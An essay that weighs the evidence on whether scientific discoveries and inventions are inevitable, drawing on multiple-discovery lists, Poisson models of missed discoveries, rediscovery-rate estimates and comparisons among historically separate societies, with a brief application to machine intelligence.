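Merton thought genius still had a role in science, though Kroeber's argument seems to leave little for it to do. He considered both the heroic view of science and the view that great scientists make no difference too extreme. He defined a scientific genius as someone whose discoveries would eventually have been made by others, but only by many of them working on different parts, so one genius does the work of "a considerable array" of lesser scientists. His evidence was that scientists of undoubted genius took part in so many multiples. William Thomson (Lord Kelvin), who searched Paris for Carnot's book, had a share in about thirty, each also found by someone else, though no other person found them all.

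On this account, a genius mainly affects when discoveries happen. Without that person, other researchers may make the same discoveries quickly in a field of thousands but take decades in a field of a dozen, and the delay grows if one missing result holds up the next.

Einstein is the usual test case. Kelly points out that in 1904 and 1905 Henri Poincaré and Hendrik Lorentz already had much of the mathematics of special relativity, and that the Nobel laureate Wilhelm Wien proposed Lorentz and Einstein for a joint prize. But he also cites Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, who thinks that neither Lorentz nor Poincaré could make Einstein's leap even after reading his paper, and that somebody else would have made it, though "not for at least ten years or more". Kelly concludes that the greatest genius can get ahead of the inevitable by "maybe 10 years", which turns Isaacson's minimum into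 an estimate. Isaacson's figure is also only a biographer's judgment, since nobody can observe how physics would have developed without Einstein.

### A count that includes the singletons

A list of simultaneous discoveries can't show what share of all discoveries are simultaneous, because it leaves out the others. Clancy observes in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists prove only that several people can have the same idea. To estimate that share, one has to start with a list of discoveries and look for duplicates of each.

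Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, did this for inventions. Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, took Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and kept about 190 from 1800 to 1970, a period old enough for historians to have studied and recent enough to have left good records. He then searched for parallel efforts and sorted them into three grades:

- Somebody described the invention, including a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld's patent application of 1926 for a kind of transistor counts, though he probably never built one. A mere wish for such a device would not.
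- Somebody made a serious attempt on roughly the right lines. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and a metal catalyst and failed, before Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded.
- Somebody else succeeded or nearly did, as Joseph Swan did with the light bulb.

He found some parallel effort for 105 of the inventions (55%) and a parallel success or near-success for 72 (38%). Neither share changed much over time, although parallel successes may have become somewhat less common in the twentieth century. The rates were also similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic and medical inventions, varying no more than expected by chance in groups that small.

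Potter suggests two reasons for so much duplication. Sometimes a new possibility appears and many people think of the same uses for it. Once experimenters understood electricity, for example, they tried to make it send messages, turn wheels and give light. In other cases an old problem is so costly that many people try to solve it with the same materials. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a reaping machine between 1786 and 1831, and seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other.

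These rates are high, but well below what some scholars claim. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the patent scholar Mark Lemley says that two or more teams invented almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time, and that the singletons often came from an accident or a mistake. Potter found no parallel effort of any kind for about 85 of the inventions he studied. Some of these may have had rivals who were never recorded or who were discouraged by an early announcement. But anyone who claims that nearly every invention is a multiple has to assume that there were a great many such rivals.

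Potter acknowledges that he often had to use his judgment, and another careful person could get somewhat different totals. He excluded Thomas Hancock's vulcanized rubber because Hancock had studied a sample of Charles Goodyear's, but he didn't exclude people merely because they might have heard of another effort. When historians called two efforts independent, he generally accepted that. He wasn't sure whether Vasily Petrov, who produced an electric arc before Humphry Davy, should count as a rival inventor of the arc lamp, since Petrov doesn't seem to have tried to make a lamp. Even Elisha Gray's telephone, the standard example of a multiple, could count as either a serious attempt or just a description. (Potter says Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Gray, while Kelly says Gray arrived three hours before Bell.)

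### Were they the same discovery?

Ogburn and Thomas credited the conservation of energy to five men. In a 1959 essay, the historian Thomas Kuhn found twelve who had grasped all or part of it by the mid-nineteenth century, and argued that hardly any two had said the same thing. Julius Robert Mayer, a ship's doctor, started by noticing that sailors' blood was bright red in the tropics. James Joule measured the heat from electric currents and from paddles turning in water. Ludwig Colding believed on religious grounds that the forces of nature cannot perish. Their papers look like one discovery to readers who already know the law that physicists later put together from them.

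Kuhn's essay is a good reason not to count energy conservation as five or twelve independent instances of the same discovery. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the law was bound to be discovered. If a doctor, a brewer's son and an engineer with theological interests can start in different places and all contribute to the same law, the law didn't depend on any one route, which is roughly what we would expect if its discovery was inevitable.

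The differences matter more with inventions. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained that compilers of these lists confuse a class of devices with a particular member of it. "The steamboat" is a class, and its several inventors built different boats. The historian Edward Constant made a similar point about steam turbines. Gustaf de Laval, who wanted to drive cream separators, aimed jets of steam at a single very fast wheel. Charles Parsons, who wanted to generate electricity, let the steam expand through a long series of wheels. Both machines are steam turbines, but without Parsons, power stations couldn't simply have used de Laval's.

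The economist Don Patinkin suggested a stricter rule, that two people have made the same discovery only if it was the central message of both their work. He therefore denied that Michał Kalecki or a group of Swedish economists had anticipated John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory*, although their writings contain similar passages. Patinkin's rule makes sense for awarding credit, but it may be too strict for judging what would have happened without Keynes, because a later reader can build on a passing remark. Journals sometimes print two teams' reports of a discovery side by side so that the teams can share the credit, and these "paper twins" also vary in how similar they are, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine.

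### Were they independent, and were they typical?

Some of the listed discoverers already knew that their problem could be solved, and that knowledge is a great help in solving it. Ogburn and Thomas named three discoverers of phosphorus, but two of them, Johann Kunckel and Robert Boyle, knew that the third, Hennig Brand, had already made it, and they had a hint about the raw material, which was urine.

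Even people who had never heard of each other often used the same sources. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. Without Wallace, Darwin would still have had the theory, but without Malthus both might have been slower to reach it. Ione (1999) explains in *Multiple Discovery* that the idea of multiples is meant to convey that scientists belong to a community and exchange what they know. The discoverers in a multiple could replace one another, as Gray could have replaced Bell, but not the community they shared.

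Military secrecy produced a clearer case of independent discovery. During the Second World War, six teams (three American, one French, one German and one Soviet) each worked out the four-factor formula, which physicists use to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. A Japanese team came close. Kelly takes the case from the historian Spencer Weart, who compared the teams' papers. The teams are unlikely to have copied one another, but they all began with the same published physics, including the German report of nuclear fission that appeared in January 1939. Their work was independent for only a few years, after a much longer period of shared research.

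Fame also distorts the count. A valuable patent gives losers a reason to sue and historians a reason to search the archives, so rivals of a famous inventor are more likely to leave a trace. Kroeber noticed that the candidates for inventor of the steamboat also had countrymen to press their claims. There is less reason to look for a second inventor of something obscure. Potter thinks this partly explains why his rates are so much higher than those from broader samples of papers and patents, though important problems also attract more people. His timeline includes some inventions whose importance became clear only later, and the overall rate still wasn't low, but he calls this weak evidence because he didn't count those inventions separately.

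A list like Potter's can include only inventions that somebody made, so it leaves out any that people could have made but never did.

### Inventions that came late

The closest thing to a missing invention is one that people could have made long before they did. Until 1733, hand weavers passed the shuttle, which carries the thread, from one hand to the other, so a wide cloth needed two weavers. That year John Kay patented a loom with a flying shuttle, which one weaver could send across a wide cloth by pulling a cord. The flying shuttle needed little besides wood, leather and cord, and people had been weaving for thousands of years.

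In 1816 the Paris physician René Laennec, reluctant to put his ear to a young woman's chest, made the first stethoscope by rolling up some sheets of paper and listening through them. Greek physicians had listened to chests more than two thousand years earlier, and Europeans had used paper for centuries.

A defender of inevitability can reply that some prerequisite was still missing. This is fairly convincing for Laennec, because hospital doctors in Paris had begun to compare their patients' symptoms with what they found at autopsy, which gave the sounds in a chest a new meaning. For Kay, the missing prerequisite is harder to name. Perhaps few people had looked for better ways to weave, which would fit Merton's condition that enough investigators must be paying attention. But if anything absent until the day of the invention counts as a prerequisite, then inventions follow promptly on their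 prerequisites by definition, and the lists are no longer evidence of inevitability.

Attention isn't enough without knowledge, either. By 1598 Spain was offering a large reward for a way to find longitude at sea, but sailors had no reliable method until the 1760s. Newton's theory of the moon's motion might have provided one, but it depended on his new mechanics and, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* notes, suffered from the limited accuracy of astronomers' measurements. The lists mostly record cases in which a society happened to have both knowledge and attention, so they can't show how long a society may have one without the other.

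### What recurs and what varies

Kelly accepts much of the objection about sameness and builds it into his theory. He holds that the general invention is inevitable in roughly the era when it appears, while its details depend on the inventor's personality, the available materials, the funding and luck. In his view, the electric light bulb was inevitable, but Thomas Edison's particular design was not. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. They used different filaments, wires, voltages and bases, but all were trying to get light from an electrically heated wire.

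This is a sensible reading of the lists, but it makes no prediction about the form a discovery will take, and Kelly grants that form can matter. The six wartime teams wrote the four-factor formula in different ways and gave it different importance. Four treated it as mere theory. Only two used it to guide experiments, and one of those built the bomb.

The theory also depends on how broadly one describes an invention. "Electric light" covers arc lamps, bulbs and LEDs, and it would be surprising if nobody had ever produced any of them. As Kelly says himself, the narrower the description, the less inevitable the invention. "General-purpose machine intelligence" is about as broad as "electric light", because it specifies what a machine can do but not how it works. If Kelly is right, people would tend to invent it more than once. But he couldn't claim on the same grounds that they would do it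 by training very large neural networks on text.

Kelly admits that a convincing proof would require running history again, but elsewhere he is more confident than that admission allows. He borrows an estimate from the inventor Danny Hillis, in which perhaps 10,000 people think of an invention, 1,000 see how it might work, 100 settle the details, 10 build a working device and one gets the world to adopt it. Kelly writes that any reasonable person would put the likelihood of somebody succeeding with the light bulb at 100%. But if 10,000 people each have one chance in 10,000, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. As Kelly points out, new people can join at every stage, which improves the odds. However, he reaches 100% only because he started with an invention that had already succeeded.

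## How likely a missed discovery is to be made later

Nobody can list the discoveries that people missed in a given period, but one can estimate their number from how often two, three or four people independently made the same discovery. The historian Derek de Solla Price explained how in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) by imagining a thousand blindfolded people who each grab an apple at random from a tree with a thousand apples. Some people get an apple to themselves, others find one or two other hands on theirs, and many apples stay on the tree.

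Any one person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of grabbing a particular apple, so the chance that all thousand people miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. More generally, when many attempts each have a small chance of success, the probability that exactly *n* of them succeed is close to

P(n) = μⁿ · e^(−μ) / n!

Here μ (mu) is the average number of successes, e is about 2.718, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. This is the Poisson model. With an average of one hand per apple (μ = 1), the formula gives 37% of apples with no hand on them, 37% with one and 26% with two or more. If discoveries happen this way, scientists can make about a quarter of them more than once and still miss over a third.

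### How well the lists fit

Price's tree happens to be the right size to compare with Merton and Barber's list. According to the formula, about 264 of its apples have two or more hands on them, and the list contains 264 multiples.

| Number of discoverers | Merton and Barber's list | Poisson model, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not counted | 368 |
| 1 | not counted | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
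| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

The match is close up to four discoverers and poor beyond that. Merton and Barber collected only multiples, so their list can't confirm the model's estimate of 368 discoveries that nobody made.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a summary of his own papers, that the Poisson model accounts for almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He published this result in 1978 and concluded that a process this dependent on luck misses a large share of the possible discoveries, so progress is "to a large measure indeterminate". The result also leaves little for the theory of the great genius to explain. A year later he tested the rival explanations on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, and chance did best, followed by the spirit of the times.

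This weakens the usual argument from multiples. Merton's followers treat a long list of multiples as a sign that discoveries were bound to happen, but the list would be much the same if scientists missed a third of their opportunities for discovery.

The exact share is less certain. Simonton calls a discovery that nobody makes a "nullton", and in 1986 he ran six computer simulations to estimate how many there might be. All six used the same basic lottery, but he added complications, such as researchers hearing of one another's successes and failures, or discoveries differing in difficulty. The simulations produced similar patterns of doubles, triples and larger multiples but different numbers of nulltons. The lists are therefore compatible with a great many missed discoveries, but can't be used to work out how many.

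The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner had proposed a different formula in 1983, in which each discovery changes the chance of the next. Like Merton, they argued that it lowers the chance, because rivals give up when they hear of a success. Simonton replied that their formula becomes the ordinary Poisson model as this effect approaches zero, and that in practice the effect is tiny. With either formula, people miss more than a third of discoveries.

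The small effect that remains is also the opposite of the one Brannigan and Wanner proposed. In a Poisson model the variance, a measure of spread, equals the mean. If successes discouraged rivals, the variance in the number of discoverers would be below the mean, but it is slightly above the mean in all three lists Simonton checked, as if one discovery made another more likely. There may be no causal link. If some problems attract more people than others, a problem with one solver is probably popular and therefore more likely to have a second.

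### An estimate from 190 inventions

Brian Potter's sample in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* allows a better estimate than the lists do, because it includes inventions with a single inventor. But it leaves out inventions that nobody made. For a sample like that, the Poisson model implies that the share with a single inventor is μe^(−μ) divided by 1 − e^(−μ), which simplifies to μ/(e^μ − 1).

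Potter found a parallel success or near-success for 72 of his 190 inventions, which leaves 118, or 62%, with one inventor. The formula gives 62% when μ is about 0.89. Since e^(−0.89) is 0.41, people would miss about 41% of comparable inventions in one such period, or about 130 in addition to the 190 that were made. With Potter's looser total of 105, which also counts failed attempts and inventions that were only described, μ is about 1.44, and the missed share falls to 24%, or about 60 inventions.

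The stricter figure is probably the better guide, since describing a transistor in a patent file is not the same as making one. Merton and Barber's list also supports it, although the two samples have little in common. In a Poisson model, the ratio of triples to doubles is μ/3, so the list's 51 triples and 179 doubles give a μ of 0.85.

An apple that everybody misses is still on the tree for the next group of people. If people reach for it in the same way in each of *k* periods, the chance that they all miss it is e^(−μ) multiplied by itself *k* times, or e^(−μk). With μ at 0.89, that chance falls from 41% after one period to 17% after two, 7% after three and about 1% after five. With μ at 1.44, it is 6% after two periods and 1% after three. The best support the model offers for inevitability is that, as with repeated rolls of a die, a society may easily miss an invention once but is unlikely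 to keep missing it.

How long it takes for a missed discovery to be made depends on the length of a period, which Potter had no reason to specify. Some of the parallel efforts he discusses were months apart, while Lilienfeld applied for his patent about twenty years before engineers at Bell Labs made their transistor. If a period lasts twenty years, five periods take a century.

The calculation assumes that people keep trying equally hard in every period and that they try independently. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, examined the second assumption among engineers from 53 firms who served on a committee writing the technical standards for mobile phones. The committee's records show which engineers attended each of its 77 meetings between 1999 and 2010, and the firms patented nearly everything they invented for the standards. Similar inventions were up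 to about five times as likely when the inventors had been at the same meeting. Kang and Bekkers couldn't observe conversations, so they had to assume that people at the same meeting talked. Still, some of the engineers were evidently guiding each other toward similar inventions, and there would have been fewer duplicates without the meetings.

### When the chances are unequal

The most important assumption is that every discovery is equally likely. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested it on four collections of multiples: Merton's 264, Simonton's 1,434, 880 from a database of protein structures, and 624 found among journal articles with the help of a language model. In all four, a few discoveries have far more discoverers than the Poisson model predicts, such as the 17 in Merton's list with five or more. Part of this excess may come from how the lists were compiled,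 because Simonton thinks compilers overlook many multiples with only a few discoverers. But the same pattern appears in the protein database, which doesn't depend on what historians noticed.

Their collection from journal articles is less reliable. It uses the disruption index, which is high when later authors cite a paper without also citing the older papers it built on, as if it had replaced them. Li and colleagues treat highly disruptive papers as multiples of each other if they share the same most cited reference. One of their cases is the structure of DNA, where James Watson and Francis Crick, and Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, replaced Linus Pauling's mistaken triple helix. The two teams were hardly independent, since Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray results before they built their model. The index can also hide real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs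 with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that it fails when one simultaneous paper cites another, and that a single missing citation can move a paper from one end of the scale to the other.

Li and colleagues take their results as support for Merton's belief that discoveries are inevitable. This is reasonable for the popular problems. But if discoverers crowd onto a few problems, fewer work on the rest, and people miss more discoveries than the simple model implies.

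Suppose that half of all possible discoveries are popular, with an average of three successes per period, and the other half are obscure, with an average of 0.1. The overall average is 1.55. If every discovery had that average, people would miss 21% in one period and would still have missed 1% after three. With the unequal averages, they miss 48% in one period and have still missed 37% after three. By then they have made practically all the popular discoveries but have not made 74% of the obscure ones. Unequal chances therefore weaken the argument from repeated attempts most, because the discoveries people miss at first are mainly ones they are likely to miss again.

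### How often ordinary research is duplicated

Potter's inventions are famous ones. Clancy brings together several attempts to measure duplication in more typical research, and the rates are far lower.

In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. It had happened at least once to 63% of them, and more than once to 16%. For 1.2%, it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that these projects were half finished on average, and so doubles this to about 2.5% per project. At that rate, a scientist with forty projects would have a 64% chance of being beaten at least once, which is close to the 63% Hagstrom found. Forty projects is plausible for a long career but high for a young scientist, so the true risk per project in 1966 may have been somewhat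 greater.

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used database records rather than scientists' memories. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, normally submit each finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until they publish. From these submissions, Hill and Stein could tell when two teams were working on closely related proteins at the same time, including teams that finished second. This happened with 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. That figure is probably the best of these estimates, because almost every structure in the field goes into the database. However, a protein is an unusually well-defined target, and two teams that solve one will get much the same answer.

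Painter and colleagues looked instead for technical words that first appeared in papers on evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011, which usually meant someone had borrowed an idea from another field. Of the 3,488 new words that authors used again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) had entered the field in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy guesses that the share of independent borrowings was closer to 2–3%. That guess agrees with the other two figures, which is encouraging.

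Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later papers regularly cite side by side, as authors do when they credit two teams with the same discovery. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. INSEAD Knowledge explains that users can set their own threshold for what counts as a twin, based on how similar the wording is, how many months separate the papers and whether a journal printed them back to back. The pairs amount to about 0.04% of the database, but most papers could never have qualified, because the method requires at least five citations for each paper and at least three later papers that cite both and have their full text available. If one paper in a hundred met these conditions, the rate among those papers would be nearly 4%, and if one in ten did, it would be 0.4%. Nobody knows which is closer, so the pairs are more useful for studying duplicate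 discoveries than for estimating how common they are.

Patents give the lowest rate of duplication. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014. If all of them involved true duplicates, they would be about 0.02% of the 6.3 million applications in the relevant years. (Potter gives this as 0.02% a year, but it is a share of applications.) The real rate is probably much higher, because inventors who learned they were late could give up before a proceeding began.

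Clancy also made a rough estimate of how often patented inventions are later reinvented. Over roughly a decade, examiners cited about 14% of a sample of 1.4 million American patents as grounds for rejecting someone else's later application as not new. Many of those applicants only had to narrow their claims. Using another study to adjust for this, Clancy estimates that inventors remade at most about 8% of patented inventions in a decade, or 0.8% a year. He doesn't put much weight on the figure, because it leaves out people who found the earlier patent and stopped, and includes some who knew of the patent and hoped to get round it. When the patent office began publishing applications after 18 months, instead of only when it granted them, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5–15%, so at least some applicants had been duplicating work they couldn't have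 known about.

### How long the wait would be

The rediscovery rate is the yearly probability that someone else would make a given discovery if its actual discoverer had not. To estimate it from these shares, Clancy imagines a researcher who drops a project that would have taken a year and had a 2–3% risk of a rival publishing first. If the rivals' chance stays at 2–3% a year, the probability that none of them has published after twenty years is between 54% (0.97²⁰) and 67% (0.98²⁰). If the project would have taken two years, the same risk is spread over twice the time, and the probability rises to between 74% and 82%.

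The same calculation gives very different waits for other rates:

| Rediscovery rate per year | Still missing after 20 years | Still missing after 100 years | Time until rediscovery is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 693 years |
| 0.8% | 85% | 45% | 86 years |
| 2% | 67% | 13% | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 5% | 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | under 0.01% | 7 years |

If a missed discovery has a 2 or 3% chance of being made each year, it will probably still be missing after twenty years but will very likely be made within a century. A person could therefore correctly call it inevitable while having almost no idea when it would come. If the chance is 0.1% a year, it is doubtful that the discovery would come on any timescale that matters to the people waiting for it.

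The rates needn't stay constant. If the chance of making a discovery starts at 2% a year and doubles every twenty years because there are more researchers, the probability that it still hasn't been made after sixty years is about 6%, compared with 30% at a constant 2%. But Clancy points out that the chance may also fall as science moves on. Researchers may leave a field, and later ones may have no reason to look for what was missed.

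These waiting times are hard to check directly, because once someone publishes a discovery, other scientists normally stop trying to make it. Wars and political rivalry have sometimes kept scientists from reading each other's work for years, and Clancy thinks what happened in those periods broadly confirms that a possible discovery can go unmade for a long time.

### Why important problems are different

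A rate of 2–3% for ordinary papers is hard to reconcile with Potter's finding that 38% of major inventions had a parallel success or near-success. The most likely explanation is that more people work on problems that look important.

The protein data provide the best evidence for this. In a companion study, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein's structure would attract, using only facts available before scientists began work on it, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how much others had already written about it. More teams worked on the proteins with higher predictions, and the most popular group of proteins received nearly fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved also received more citations over five years, 26 compared with 17 for the others.

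Citations and patents also suggest that more important discoveries are more likely to be made by someone else. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to have lost a race to a discovery, even after he controlled for how many papers they had published. Patent examiners also used valuable patents to block later applications more often than they used other patents. This is weaker evidence, because imitators have more reason to copy valuable patents.

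Potter's estimate of 0.89 successes per period, on average, implies a yearly rediscovery rate of about 8.5% if a period lasts ten years and about 4.4% if it lasts twenty. Clancy uses 10% a year as an illustration for important work, which seems a little high as an average for major inventions but quite plausible for the most sought-after ones.

People can solve a problem surprisingly fast once their attention is on it. In *Creativity in Science* (2004), Simonton retells an informal experiment by the cognitive psychologist Herbert Simon. On eight occasions Simon told colleagues who were good applied mathematicians about some data that followed an exponential curve at large values and a straight line at small ones, and asked for a smooth formula that would fit both. Five of the eight found one within minutes. It was Max Planck's formula for the radiation from a hot body, for which he won a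 Nobel Prize. Their task was much easier than Planck's because Simon had already chosen the problem, cleaned up the data and told them what sort of answer he wanted, and that work was a large part of Planck's achievement.

Scientists can't race to make a discovery that none of them is looking for. Simonton lists many discoveries of this kind, including X-rays, penicillin and Teflon. The same accident can happen more than once, but it leads to a discovery only if someone recognizes what they have found. In 1890 Arthur Goodspeed, a physicist in Philadelphia, accidentally made an X-ray photograph and put it aside. He understood what it was only after Wilhelm Röntgen announced the discovery of X-rays almost six years later.

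Clancy concludes that the main lines of scientific and technical knowledge are fairly robust, but the smaller branches are not. If a randomly chosen paper had never been written, he thinks it quite plausible that nobody would have produced the same result within twenty years, but somebody else probably would have if people knew the discovery was important. He sees the greatest danger in ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few researchers compete to find them and a good deal may depend on them.

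The available evidence seems to support this, but there is little evidence about such ideas. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a post on a discussion forum, points out that scholars have compiled many lists of multiples, but apparently none of discoveries that no one else was close to making.

### A visible goal and its obscure steps

As a goal, general-purpose machine intelligence belongs among the discoveries with high rediscovery rates. People could see that it would be valuable long before they could build it, since a machine able to do most intellectual work could earn some of what the world now pays people to do that work. As with electric light, many different designs would also count as success. A rediscovery rate of 10% a year seems a cautious guess for a case in which one team drops out when the others already have the necessary knowledge and tools.

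However, the rate applies only from that point on. A valuable goal can attract many people, but if they all lack the same piece of knowledge, they all have to wait for it, as the seekers of longitude did.

A step towards machine intelligence may have a much lower rediscovery rate than machine intelligence itself. The person who takes it may be working on something else, such as a problem in pure mathematics or a component for another kind of machine, and may have few rivals because nobody expects the result to matter. Suppose such a step has a rediscovery rate of 2% a year, and no one can build an intelligent machine without it. If its discoverer had done something else, somebody else would have had an even chance of finding it within 34 years, no matter how many companies wanted the machine.

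The delay is shorter if people can tell what is missing. Engineers who know that they need a faster switch or a better way to train a network will look for one, and will compete to find it much as they compete to reach the larger goal. The delay is also shorter if several methods would work. If there are five, and each has an independent 2% chance of being discovered in a given year, the chance that at least one is discovered that year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. The time needed for a 50% chance of discovery then falls from 34 years with one method to about seven with five, although the resulting machine may work quite differently.

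## What separated societies and divided scientific communities found on their own

Nobody can rerun history, but some groups have lived or worked apart for long enough that their discoveries can be compared. If they reached the same results without contact, those results probably didn't depend on one person or one lucky event. Societies on different continents were apart for more than ten thousand years, though few left records of how they made their discoveries. In the twentieth century, wars and governments divided scientists for much shorter periods, but those scientists left much better records.

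### Farming, cities and writing

The last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago. Over the next seven thousand years or so, people took up farming independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America, each time with different plants. Modern humans had by then existed for some 300,000 years, so it needs explaining why farming began in so many places within this period. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger proposed in 2001 that the ice-age climate had been too dry and changeable for farming anywhere. They argued that when the climate became more stable, farming became possible on several continents, and many people there began to farm.

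Cities and states followed in several of these regions. People also invented writing independently at least three times, in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica (roughly southern Mexico and northern Central America), and perhaps a fourth time in Egypt.

Barnett and colleagues' main example is the meeting of Spaniards and Aztecs in 1519. Both peoples had irrigated and terraced fields, street grids around central plazas, dyed cotton cloth, money, monumental stone buildings, a monarch, hereditary nobles and officials who collected taxes. The likeness is real, but Spain had inherited most of these things. Zero, which they also list, reached Spain from India through Arab mathematicians, and the Spanish alphabet goes back to the eastern Mediterranean. The comparison is therefore between the Americas and a connected Eurasia, which makes only two independent cases.

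The Americas also offer evidence against Barnett and colleagues' conclusion that certain technologies and social structures "must emerge at given developmental stages". Potters on the Gulf coast of Mexico made small clay animals with axles and working wheels, yet nobody in Mesoamerica seems to have built a cart, probably mainly because they had no horses or oxen to pull one. But they didn't build wheelbarrows either, which need no animal. Europeans apparently used carts for more than four thousand years before they began using wheelbarrows in about 1200. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the things that distant civilizations developed separately, but the earliest wheeled vehicles in Eurasia appear so close together, around 3500 BC, that archaeologists can't tell whether people there invented them once or several times.

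The Inca governed perhaps ten million people without wheeled vehicles, money or conventional writing. Their officials kept records on khipus, sets of knotted cords in which the type and position of a knot represented a digit in a decimal number. Scholars still disagree about whether khipus also recorded words. A large state evidently needs some way to keep accounts, but writing isn't the only one.

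The dates vary even more than the forms. People in Mesopotamia and Mexico began growing crops within about two thousand years of each other, but by most accounts the first Mesoamerican states appeared about three thousand years after the first Mesopotamian ones. A gap that long does little to weaken the claim that states were bound to arise eventually, but it would greatly weaken a claim that something was bound to arise within a few centuries.

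Some isolated societies had neither cities nor writing when Europeans reached them. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland more than ten thousand years ago, leaving a population of a few thousand. Tasmanians didn't farm, and they stopped making bone tools about 3,500 years ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that Tasmania had too few people to preserve complicated skills, while his critics think Tasmanians had less use for the tools. If Henrich is right, convergence depends on having enough people, as it does among modern researchers.

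### Why advanced knowledge is different

Early farmers could improve their crops without a theory. Someone who kept the seeds of the best plants had a better harvest within a year or two, and each small improvement was useful by itself. People could improve pots, ovens and canals in the same way. Modern physics required a long series of steps. Many of them had no practical use at the time, and people could test them only with special instruments. If a society has a 90% chance of taking each of twenty such steps in a given period, and the chances are independent, the probability that it takes all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

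Mathematicians need few instruments, and separate groups of them reached some of the same advanced results. Around 1400, Madhava and his followers in Kerala, in southern India, found that π/4 equals the infinite series 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … Gottfried Leibniz found the same series in the 1670s, and historians have no good evidence that it had reached Europe from India. In Japan, which then kept out most European books, Seki Takakazu worked out a sequence of fractions that his students published in 1712. Jakob Bernoulli's account of the same sequence came out in Switzerland a year later.

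These cases count in favour of inevitability, at least for mathematics. But neither the Indian nor the Japanese mathematicians went on to develop a physics like Newton's. It was apparently much easier for separate societies to reach the same particular results than to arrive at the same whole way of studying nature.

### Needham's question

Joseph Needham was a Cambridge biochemist who learned Chinese in his late thirties and spent most of his remaining life writing a vast history, *Science and Civilisation in China*, which began to appear in 1954. He showed that the Chinese were the first to have printing, gunpowder, the magnetic compass and cast iron. He then asked why modern science, which he described as "the mathematization of hypotheses about Nature", had arisen only in the West and only in Galileo's time. Sivin (1982), in *Why the Scientific Revolution Did Not Take Place in China*,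 calls this the classic form of the problem. Caixin's *Why the Scientific Revolution Did Not Occur in China* (2022) points out that Needham's question is two questions, one about science and one about technology. A country can lead the world in making iron without a theory of chemistry, much as Newcomen built an engine without a theory of heat.

China was not the only place where modern science might have begun. Greek scholars had mathematical proof, a good estimate of the size of the earth and, by the first century BC at the latest, a bronze machine with at least thirty gears that predicted eclipses. In the second century AD Ptolemy measured how light bends as it enters water. Richard Carrier, who writes about Roman science, argues that the Roman elite respected such work but never made it a normal part of their culture, and that no emperor founded anything like a scientific society before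 the crisis of the third century. He may be right, but this does little to explain why modern science didn't begin in Rome.

Scholars in the Islamic world adopted and improved Greek science. Around 1020, Ibn al-Haytham tested theories of light by experiment. In fourteenth-century Damascus, Ibn al-Shatir described the moon's motion with a model mathematically the same as the one Copernicus published in 1543, and historians still argue over whether Copernicus borrowed it. Soon after 1300, Kamal al-Din al-Farisi in Persia and Theodoric of Freiberg in Germany each explained the rainbow by studying light in a glass globe of water, a stand-in for a raindrop. Neither knew of the other, but both had learned from Ibn al-Haytham's optics.

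In China under the Song dynasty (960–1279), Shen Kuo recorded that a compass needle doesn't point exactly south, and Su Song built an astronomical clock tower driven by water. Invaders carried off the clock after taking the capital in 1127. In 1247 Qin Jiushao published a way of solving equations that the English schoolmaster William Horner rediscovered in 1819.

Greek, Islamic and Song scholars therefore had many of the ingredients of modern science, including experiments, precise instruments and advanced mathematics. But Islamic scholars started from Greek books, and Europeans later started from Greek and Arabic ones. The scientific revolution in Europe was a late stage of this shared tradition, and only China comes close to a separate attempt at modern science.

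### Explanations for Europe

Toby Huff, in *The Rise of Early Modern Science* (1993), uses law to explain why modern science arose in Europe. From the twelfth century, European lawyers treated universities and towns as corporations that could own property and make their own rules, which gave scholars some protection from rulers and the church. In China, the state made its astronomers keep their work secret, and ambitious young men studied the Confucian classics because the examinations for government posts required it. Huff's account explains how Europeans could debate Aristotle in relative safety, but it explains less well why they took another four hundred years to replace him, or why so many of those who did, such as Tycho Brahe and Robert Boyle, worked outside universities.

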